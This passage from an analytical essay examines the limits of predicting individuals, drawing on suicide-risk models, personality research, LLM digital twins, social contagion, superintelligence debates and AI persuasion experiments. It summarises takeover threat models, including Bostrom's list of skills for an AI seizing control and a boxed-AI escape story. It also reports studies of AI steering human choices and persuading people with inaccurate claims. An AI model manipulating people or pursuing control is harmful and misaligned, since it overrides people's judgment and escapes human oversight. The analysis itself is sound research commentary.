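*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed patients over time, the models flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. About 6% of the people they flagged died by suicide. The models did no better than the questionnaires clinicians had used for decades.

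The likelihood ratio for suicide was about 10. The table shows how, at that ratio, the share of correct flags depends on how common the outcome is.

| Outcome within a year | How common it is | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
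| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Some studies make their models look better by choosing equal numbers of patients who did and did not harm themselves. In such a sample, the model with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be right about 80% of the patients it flags, compared with 4% in the clinic.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* that pessimism about predicting suicide is not evidence-based. They reviewed 167 models, but researchers had tested only 14 of these on new groups of patients. The median C index in those tests was 0.81, which is comparable to models in other areas of medicine. Like the AUC, the C index measures how well a model ranks people. The reviewers judged that five models performed well on new patients, but they rated every study that developed a model as at high risk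 of bias.

Both reviews include a model by Simon and colleagues that predicts suicide in the 90 days after a mental health visit. Seyedsalehi and colleagues count it among the five good models. According to Spittal and colleagues' figures, it flagged fewer than 5% of cases, and these included 48% of the suicides, but only 0.3% of its flags were followed by a suicide. The reviews disagree mainly about what such a model is for. A clinic with a cheap and harmless form of help, such as a phone call, might use it to decide whom to call first, but a flag could not justify keeping somebody in the hospital.

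Predictions are more precise in higher-risk groups but still miss many people. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026) studied depressed young people. Of the 10% the model ranked at highest risk, 20% attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the rest, but about six in ten attempts were in the lower-risk group. The study included few attempts, so these figures are rough.

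Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals stop using such scores to decide who gets help after self-harm. Instead, hospitals would assess every patient's needs and offer everyone the kinds of follow-up care that have worked in trials.

### Averaging over one person's days

Errors can also cancel within one person. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed studies that used personality tests to predict what people did in a particular situation. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.30. The book started the person-situation debate, in which some psychologists argued that behavior depends mostly on the situation and others defended the importance of personality traits.

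Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the studies had tried to predict single acts. He had people record their feelings and behavior every day for several weeks. A person's feelings and behavior on one day were a poor guide to those on another, but their average over many days closely matched their average over other days.

A standard formula shows why. If behavior on any two days has a correlation of r across people, then two averages of k days each have a correlation of

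k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table uses r = 0.30. The last column shows how well the average predicts a single new day.

| Days in the average | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.55 |

If the gym had this kind of data on its members, it could use 20 days of records to predict quite well how often Maria will come in the next 20 days. It could predict much less well whether she will come next Tuesday, and even with an endless record, the R² for a single day would be only 0.30. So Mischel was right that single acts are hard to predict from a trait, but as Epstein pointed out, this doesn't show that people lack stable traits.

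The formula assumes that Maria's usual level stays the same and that her good and bad days are independent. A new job can change the level, and a week of flu affects seven days in a row.

Mischel and Philip Peake answered Epstein in 1982 with a study of college students' conscientiousness. Averaging made a student's behavior in the same kind of situation look very stable over time, but it did much less to show consistency across different kinds of situation. A student's attendance in January may predict her attendance in March without predicting whether she hands in her work on time.

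### When the group's pattern fits nobody

A pattern found across a group may not hold for each of its members. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) give an example from typing in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. Across people, faster typists make fewer mistakes because they are more experienced, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Someone who applied the group's pattern to a single typist would wrongly advise them to speed up to make fewer mistakes.

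Fisher and colleagues looked for such differences in six datasets in which people had repeatedly reported or recorded the same things. In one, 78 people, some of them with anxiety or depression, rated their feelings and behavior four times a day for about a month. Across people, fear and avoiding activities had an average correlation of 0.46. Within one person over time, the correlation averaged only 0.23 and varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If these correlations follow a bell curve, about one person in six has a correlation of zero or less. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (2023) points out that a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

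Some of this variation is due to chance, because each person's correlation comes from a limited number of reports. With 130 independent reports each, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08, so most of the variation probably reflects real differences between people.

In four of the nine comparisons, the average correlation within people was close to the correlation across people. But individuals still varied around that average, so the correlation across people was a poor guide to any one person.

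The paper reports that ratings varied 4 to 13 times as much within individuals as between them, but this gap seems to come largely from averaging. For depressed mood, the standard deviations were 22.0 points within individuals and 2.8 between them. The 2.8 seems to describe how much the average of 78 people varied from one occasion to the next, not how much the people differed from one another. If 78 people each vary by 22 points independently, their average varies by 22 ÷ √78 = 2.5 points. Averaging would therefore produce roughly the reported figure even if the people were very different.

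Predicting how Maria behaves when she is afraid requires repeated observations of her. Even a perfect study of 10,000 other people gives only a starting guess about her.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models also seem to predict groups better than individuals. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 average effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. In the 2024 version of their study, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85. The Columbia-led team found a correlation of only 0.20 between individual people's answers and those of their digital twins.

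The first figure measures how well the model distinguishes treatments with large effects from treatments with small ones, and the second measures how well it distinguishes people. Average effects are easier to predict because the differences between participants mostly cancel out. A model can therefore do well on the first measure by predicting which arguments persuade Americans in general, without any information about Maria.

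Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested a similar idea on 276 real-world experiments from the economics literature. Their system predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly, but was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 78% is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would have been to predict success every time. As with the digital twins, the model's training data may also have included reports of well-known experiments.

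*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that a model can produce realistic survey answers and still get a treatment's effect wrong. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and a message raises support to 43%. A model that predicts 41% without the message and 40% with it is off by only 1 and 3 points, but it wrongly predicts that the message lowers support.

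### When people copy each other

Groups become hard to predict when their members copy one another. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment called Music Lab. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

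All eight worlds started with the same songs and similar visitors, but different songs became hits in each. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular ones less popular, than when people chose alone.

Copying can make a group's choices much harder to predict. Suppose two songs are equally good and each starts with one download. Each of 10,000 visitors then downloads one of them, choosing each song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. If the visitors chose independently, each song would get 5,000 downloads on average, with a standard deviation of 50. With copying, every total from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely, and the standard deviation is about 2,900. Adding more visitors doesn't make each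 song's share more predictable, because the early choices influence all the later ones.

Copying, however, makes the individual visitor easier to predict. Once one song has 90% of the downloads, guessing that the next visitor will choose it is right 90% of the time. Averaged over all possible outcomes, someone who sees the counts predicts the next visitor's choice correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% if visitors choose independently.

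Posts on social media spread partly because people copy each other. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often people would share a link on Twitter before anybody had shared it. They had 852 million posts, along with details about the users and the content. Their best model had an R² of 0.48, and a model that used only the user's past success did almost as well. A model that used only features of the content had an R² below 0.05.

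One model of how posts spread predicted averages much better than single cases. The R² was 0.98 when its average predictions were compared with average results, but 0.34 for single posts. The model could identify the kinds of posts that tend to spread, but not reliably which individual posts would.

Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining error is due to chance, but acknowledge that better features might reduce it. They therefore also simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users, where they could control what information the predictor had. Accurate prediction was possible if the predictor had complete information about the network and the posts were nearly equal in quality. Small errors in estimating a post's quality, or slightly larger differences in quality between posts, substantially lowered the best possible accuracy.

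Predictions of how far a post will spread are much more accurate once it has begun to spread. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) warn in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that this is a different task, because it identifies which posts will keep spreading without explaining why they succeeded. Such predictions are still useful to somebody who can wait before acting. For example, a music company could release several new songs to small audiences and check whether the same ones succeed in each before choosing which to promote.

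## What a far more intelligent predictor would gain

The simulated posts in the previous section could become predictable when the predictor knew everything about the network. Some people expect a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, to know real people almost as completely. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) calls it a "common fantasy" that such a system could answer any question, including what a person will decide next year. The best-known writers on superintelligence make a weaker claim.

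### What proponents claim

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists skills that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, they include improving its own intelligence, strategizing and social manipulation. An AI doesn't need to start with all of them, because one that is very good at research might build its own social skills. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* points out that Bostrom sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. In that sense, a superintelligence predicts better than people by definition, but we can't infer from the definition how well anyone could predict Maria.

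In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also define superintelligence by comparison with humans, as a mind far more capable than any human at "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem" (quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Another Semi-Outsider Review*). Suppose Maria's best friend predicts her choices correctly 70% of the time, and no predictor could do better than 80%. A superintelligence that reached 80% would be much better than the friend but still wrong one time in five.

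To get from there to near certainty, someone has to argue that a strong enough modeler would find people simple. One argument is that human thinkers use very little of the information in front of them. In a 2008 essay, *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. If that is right, a superintelligence might learn far more about Maria from an hour of her conversation than a psychologist would.

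The example is a poor guide to predicting people, even if the claim about the apple is true. Gravity affects every apple in the same way, so a predictor can learn about all of them by observing one. But whether Maria's landlord will sell her building is a fact about one landlord, and Maria's conversation may contain no evidence about it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a more modest argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It treats knowledge of people and societies as a skill like any other. Some humans learn a great deal about people from reading, meeting others and occasionally running experiments, and a system that learns more from each example could overtake them. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. The group also sees no reason why learning should reach its limit at the human level, especially since humans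 differ so much from one another.

This is a good argument that learning error could shrink a great deal. But those conversations would mostly teach a system how people in general respond, which, as the previous section showed, is easier to predict than how one person will respond.

### The case against

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask what a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory still couldn't do. They point out that humans can be close to the best possible performance at a task either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn as children how to never lose at tic-tac-toe, so extra intelligence is useless there. It does help in chess, where computers have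 beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no amount of intelligence can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times.

Heninger and Johnson think predicting people is partly like predicting a game of pinball, because chaos in the brain amplifies differences too small to measure. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, but say nobody has settled how much of the brain is chaotic or how much the chaos affects what people do.

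Two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead someone has to plan, because long-term decisions depend on rules of thumb rather than detailed predictions. Their evidence, as AI Impacts describes it, is Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts that the data support the argument, because chief executives may have been picked partly for charm and good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find. But it agrees that each further gain in intelligence is worth less when the system is chaotic.

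In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that in some fields, chance causes most of the remaining prediction error and humans are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting as already falsified or soon to be. Elections are group outcomes, so whoever is right, the result will be weak evidence of how near friends and psychologists are to the limit of predicting one person.

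### Replies to the argument from chaos

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that the essay confuses whether an AI could be far more capable than humanity with whether it could be omniscient. One argues that an AI doing the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each running at 100 times human speed, would be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient. The commenter agrees that chaos would prevent anyone from forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts and behavior days ahead, but calls such a forecast "a crazy thing to expect anyway".

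*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos is common and plans require prediction, humans shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they clearly can. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes intelligence useless, but Heninger and Johnson explicitly reject that view.

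The other common reply is that a chaotic system can be controlled without being predicted. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. This changes the question from what Maria will do if left alone to what somebody could get her to do. The two sides disagree less about the first question than their titles suggest, since neither expects anyone to know everything a person will do.

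### Which limits intelligence would remove

The table sorts the sources of error from the earlier sections by what would remove them.

| Source of error | What would remove it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the wrong pattern | Better learning | The right pattern is already in the data |
| Few people in the data are like this person | Better learning or more people | General knowledge can stand in for some missing examples |
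| Nobody recorded something that matters, or the record is too coarse | Better measurement | Different people look identical in the data |
| The information exists but is private | Access to messages, medical records or sensors | Thinking harder doesn't open a locked diary |
| The data don't cover the situation | A trial of that situation | Records of ordinary days may not show what happens when the price doubles |
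| Something happens after the prediction | A shorter horizon | By then, the event is a fact the predictor can use |
| The person lets a coin or a hardware random number generator decide | Nothing available to an outside observer | The choice doesn't depend on anything in the person's past |
| Noise in the brain tips a close decision | Nothing available to an outside observer | The differences are too small to track and grow too fast |
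| The prediction is about the effect of an intervention on one person | Nothing that would let anyone observe it | Only one of the two outcomes happens |

Intelligence alone directly helps only with the first two rows, though it can help indirectly with others. A superintelligence might infer a private fact from public ones, such as a wish for a child from what somebody reads and buys, but only if the private fact has left some trace. It could also design better sensors or more informative trials.

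Better information can also move an error from one row to another. Bella's father died after the interviews at age 9, so for the survey his death was a later event. If a scan that year would have shown a failing heart, the failure to predict his death was partly due to a missing measurement. A superintelligence with access to everyone's medical records and the location of every car could foresee many illnesses and accidents. It would have to follow far more than Maria, because much of what will happen to her depends on other people.

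In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. The private-data row shows one such limit. A phone company with ordinary software and a record of Maria's movements may predict where she will be tonight better than a superintelligence that knows only her age and job.

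The last row needs a qualification, because a predictor may be almost sure of an individual treatment effect even though nobody can observe it. For example, if Maria has moved to another country, a free session with a trainer won't bring her back to the gym.

### What stronger models have gained so far

If the table is right, a stronger model should gain little once a weaker one has extracted most of what a fixed dataset contains. The evidence so far fits this. Complex models predicted only slightly better than simple ones in the Fragile Families data, a neural network did no better than decision trees on the Dutch registers, and newer language models did not improve the Columbia-led team's digital twins.

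The Stanford-led study comes closest to testing two generations of AI on rich personal data. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o used two-hour interviews to match people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when retested. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 87% with the same interviews in the 2026 revision. The two versions of the study may not have used exactly the same test questions, so the comparison is rough, but a much more capable model seems to have gained only about two percentage points.

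This pattern may not hold for a superintelligence. The models may all have missed the same things, and on the Columbia data, a simple regression found information that the language model had missed in the same records. Nobody knows how much more a better predictor could have found.

The other reason is that most of the data were thin. Standard methods can use nearly everything in a row of 100 facts about income, age and marriage, so a more intelligent predictor would gain little from it. It might gain more from ten years of someone's messages, recordings and movements. Those records could show patterns that decision trees can't find in a table, and a superintelligence might notice that Maria jokes when she is worried, or that she praises a plan most warmly just before dropping it.

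The Stanford-led interviews also give some reason for doubt here, because deleting most of each transcript hardly reduced the twins' accuracy. Either most of an interview repeats what the first part reveals, or the model couldn't use the rest. To find out which, researchers could give each new model the same long records and the same questions, including some about what people did months later. If scores kept rising from one model to the next, the earlier models had failed to use some of the information in the records.

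### Knowing the odds and knowing the outcome

A predictor that extracts everything from its data may still be able to give only a probability. Suppose the gym's model gives each of 100 members a 70% chance of renewing. The best guess for each member is that they will renew, and it will be right for about 70 of them. A superintelligence studies the members and finds that 50 have a 95% chance and the other 50 have a 45% chance. Suppose these are the exact odds, so any remaining uncertainty is chance.

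It now predicts that the first 50 will renew and the others will leave. It will be right for 95% of the first group and 55% of the second, or 75% overall. Its average squared error is 0.15, about 30% lower than the gym's 0.21. The gym could use the superintelligence's odds to decide whom to call, but the superintelligence will still be wrong about one member in four, however long it thinks.

If 70 of the members were certain to renew and the other 30 were certain to leave, a perfect predictor would be right about all 100. Claiming that a predictor could be nearly certain about what people will do therefore implies that nearly every choice has a probability close to 0 or 1, given everything an observer could learn before it is made. This may well be true of where Maria will sleep tonight, but there is little reason to think it is true of which of two similar job offers she will accept next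 year.

Checking whether the odds are right takes many predictions. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The gym's model is calibrated even though it gives every member the same odds. A good predictor must also give different people different odds.

AI Impacts thinks that even the odds of what a person will do may sometimes be impossible to predict. Weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days, and it suggests that a detailed brain simulation might likewise do worse than ordinary rules of thumb about people. It also warns that in some chaotic systems, the odds themselves change unpredictably. But a simulation doesn't have to follow Maria exactly to help estimate her odds. Weather services run a forecast many times from slightly different starting points and count how often it rains. If a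 predictor ran many slightly different copies of Maria and 80 in 100 accepted the job, 80% could be a good estimate of her odds of accepting, as long as the copies made decisions the way she does.

### Twenty steps ahead

Small errors become large ones when a prediction depends on a chain of earlier predictions. AI Impacts describes a kind of story in which an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI having the means to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because the chain will run into something chaotic somewhere along the way.

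Even without chaos, a prediction is less likely to be entirely right the more steps it covers. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the predictor has a 95% chance of getting each one right if it got the earlier ones right. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance of being right about each step | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
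|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To be 95% sure of a 20-step chain, a predictor would have to be right about each step 99.7% of the time.

A predictor that sees each of Maria's moves before predicting the next one keeps its mistakes from compounding. It still has only a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 steps, but one mistake no longer makes later predictions wrong, so on average it gets about 19 of the 20 right. If it had to predict all 20 in advance, and every prediction after the first mistake were also wrong, it would average only about 12.

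On the same assumptions, a predictor that is right 99% of the time but has to commit in advance gets about 18 of the 20 steps right. A predictor that is right only 90% of the time gets about the same number if it looks again after each step. A predictor that can keep watching may therefore do as well as a far more capable one that can't, because looking again replaces one long horizon in the earlier table with 20 short ones.

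These figures exaggerate the compounding in everyday life, because people often return to their routines. If Maria misses her bus on Monday, a forecast of her Monday morning will be wrong, but the forecast for Tuesday is as good as before. Chains matter most when one step determines whether the next is possible. For example, Maria has to get an interview before anyone can offer her the job.

Observing a person again is useful only if the predictor can still change its forecast or its plans. A bank can check a borrower's account every month, but it has to decide whether to make a five-year loan before the first payment is due.

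## Whether manipulating a person requires predicting them

A person, like the double pendulum in the previous section, may be easier to steer than to predict. Manipulating someone means getting them to do what the manipulator wants by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. A forecaster has to work out which of many things Maria will do, while a manipulator has already chosen one and only has to bring it about.

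Suppose a gym manager wants to know in January whether Maria will renew her membership in June. A good forecast would have to account for her job, her health and much else that affects her decision. If he only wants her to renew, he can respond to events as they happen. When a new job takes up her evenings, he can offer her morning classes without having foreseen the job.

Reliably steering a choice makes it predictable. If the manager could always get Maria to renew, anyone who knew this and knew he wanted her to renew could predict that she would. So nobody can reliably steer a choice that stays unpredictable whatever they do, such as one Maria makes by flipping a coin. But a manipulator who can act may need to know much less in advance than a forecaster who can only watch.

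### Correcting instead of forecasting

Engineers call the manager's approach feedback control. The University of Sheffield's course chapter *Introduction to feedback* presents it as a way to get the wanted result from a system despite what people can't measure, model or predict.

A heater on a timer depends on a forecast. Suppose it adds 2°C an hour to a room that starts at 16°C, and the target is 20°C. On a mild night the room loses 1°C an hour, so four hours of heating are enough. On a cold night it loses 1.5°C an hour, and four hours bring it only to 18°C. A thermostat reaches 20°C on both nights, after four hours on the mild one and eight on the cold one, without any information about the weather. It only has to detect whether the room is too cold or too warm and switch the heater on or off in response.

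A thermostat works because its heater is certain to warm the room. If it were wired to a cooling unit instead, it would make a cold room colder. A manipulator may not know whether an action will encourage or discourage the person. For example, a free session with a trainer could put Maria off the gym, and the manager can't observe its effect on her.

The heater must also be strong enough. If the room loses 2.5°C an hour and the heater adds less than that, the room will never reach 20°C, however often the thermostat checks. The reading must be accurate too, but Maria may sound enthusiastic on the phone after she has decided to leave. Mistakes must also be reversible. A campaign can adjust its messages until polling day, but it can't correct a vote afterwards.

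### When steering does need a model

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a system must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it does nearly as well as possible on a sufficiently varied set of goals, each requiring several steps. The proof also shows how to extract that model from the system's choices.

As a simplified example, suppose a system can invite Maria to ten classes and must choose whether to aim for her accepting at most three invitations or at least four. If it is good at reaching goals, it will choose the likelier goal. Repeating the choice with different cutoffs shows where it switches from one to the other, and therefore roughly what probability it assigns to her accepting an invitation. It could not choose well every time without having that information somewhere inside it.

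This result is the main objection to the idea that a manipulator doesn't need prediction, but it applies only to systems with a wide range of goals. It also assumes that the system can observe everything relevant and can get from any situation to any other, which isn't true of a person's life. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with chance and partial observation, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a world model.

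The proof implies that a flexible manipulator would need to know how likely Maria is to respond to each thing it might do, and records of her ordinary days may not contain that information. It doesn't imply that the manipulator could forecast her life, because an accurate model in this sense can consist of odds.

### More attempts, easier targets, fewer options

A manipulator who predicts a person poorly can still succeed by using feedback or by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90% at 22 attempts.

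The calculation assumes that everyone has the same 10% chance of yielding to each attempt. The table compares this population with two others in which 10% of people also yield to the first attempt.

| Who yields | After 1 attempt | After 5 | After 22 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody, 10% of the time | 10% | 41% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% of people never, the rest 12.5% of the time | 10% | 39% | 76% | 80% |
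| 10% of people always, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If 20% of people never yield, the overall success rate can't pass 80%, however many attempts the manipulator makes. An experiment with only one attempt per person can't distinguish the three rows, so it doesn't show how many people would yield to repeated attempts.

In real cases, attempts also aren't independent, because people remember earlier ones. If the chance of success starts at 10% but halves after every failure, even endless attempts succeed with fewer than 19% of people. If the chance stays at 10% but Maria has a one-in-five chance of no longer responding after each failure, the manipulator eventually succeeds 36% of the time. Failures can also help the manipulator by showing what doesn't work. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether Maria notices that someone is trying to influence her.

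A manipulator who doesn't need a particular person can choose someone easier to manipulate. Suppose a buyer wants a flat in Maria's building, where each of the 40 owners has a 5% chance of agreeing to sell. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will agree is 87%, compared with 5% if the buyer needs Maria's flat. A buyer who would take any flat doesn't need to predict which owner will agree. If the owners' chances differed, a model that only ranked them by how likely they were to agree would show the buyer whom to ask first.

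Someone who controls a person's options can sometimes determine what that person does without predicting it. If the gym closes its Tuesday class, Maria won't attend it, whatever she would have preferred. This is power rather than manipulation, because it doesn't affect her judgment. Controlling information is closer to manipulation. Someone who decides which reviews Maria reads can influence which gym she joins while knowing little about her, as long as she doesn't look elsewhere.

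### Steering choices in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steered people's choices in three simple tasks. They first trained a small neural network to predict a person's next choice in a task from the earlier ones, using records of how people had behaved. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, by having it practice on the first network instead of on people. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants.

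The first task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to test whether quantitative models of choice influence people better than general psychological principles do. On each turn, a participant picked the left or the right square and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so neither was the better choice overall.

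The network had learned from 484 earlier participants. The adversary got 157 new participants to choose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that would be expected with equal rewards. It tended to assign rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

The adversary needed predictions to do this. It relied on a probability for the person's next choice, updated after every turn with what the person had just done. In simulations, steering also worked better when the model described the right kind of chooser. An adversary trained on people's choices steered a simulated person to the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm. But the predictions extended only a little way ahead and required no facts about the person beyond their choices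 in the task.

In the second task, participants had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it got no information about how the participant was doing. The 139 participants who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. A model of people in general was enough to raise the error rate, but only slightly.

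The third task was a ten-round investment game in which the adversary decided how much of each investment to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to share fairly. The first version returned a lot in the early rounds and much less later, and it earned more than the fair version. The fair version reduced the gap between the two players' earnings, so the same method can also steer people toward cooperation.

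These programs controlled nearly everything that mattered in the task, the stakes were a few cents, and participants had no reason to suspect an opponent. Participants in the first task still went against the adversary on 30% of their choices. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that their method depends on how well the network predicts behavior in situations the original participants never faced.

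### What personal data adds to persuasion

Unlike manipulation, persuasion can work through good arguments, but it is the form of influence researchers have measured best in AI systems. If manipulation depended on predicting the individual, a system with facts about a person should be much more persuasive than one without them.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assigned 900 people to short online debates against another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

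The best-known result is that GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with human opponents who had no facts. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 1.81 ÷ 2.81 = 64% of the time, leaving out ties. To learn what the facts added, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without them. The original article called that difference statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the facts, but the 95% range runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the study can't rule out either no benefit or a large one.

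In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They tested three ways of using personal information. In the first, they gave the model the participant's initial view and the reasons for it. In the second, they trained the model on earlier conversations that came with the same kind of information, plus nine facts about each person. In the third, a separate model used all of this to pick the reply it predicted would persuade that person most.

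Using personal information moved people's views by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Instructing the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence moved views 2.3 points more than a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in their effect on people's views.

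Other studies found larger benefits. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological traits influenced their attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found no benefit from matching political messages to demographic facts, but describe this result as a possible lower limit on what AI can do. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), argues that the useful question is which kind of personalization works best and by how much. An ideal persuader would never do worse with personal data than without it, because it could ignore the data.

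The gains so far may be small because the systems had little information about each person and used it poorly. Age and party affiliation are weak predictors of which argument will persuade a particular person, and the digital twins built from 500 survey answers were also poor at distinguishing one person from another. The experiments therefore don't show what a system could do with years of someone's messages and a better way of learning from them.

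### Out-persuading experts

Current systems persuade well without that knowledge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's views on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

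| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received coaching based on the AI that beat them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An AI could therefore mislead people as effectively as it informs them, without predicting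 anything particular about them.

The advantage extended to a small real decision. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Much of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

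All of these figures are averages, so they don't show how many people the AI moved. The share of people who changed sides is closer to what a manipulator would need. Among those who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. More than half therefore still didn't support it after talking to the AI, and some of the 48% would probably have changed their answer without any conversation.

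The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again after 5 to 10 months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

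### One named person

Suppose the buyer wants Maria's flat specifically, and wants her to sell within six months at a price she would regret. Even a very persuasive system would be unlikely to succeed, for several reasons.

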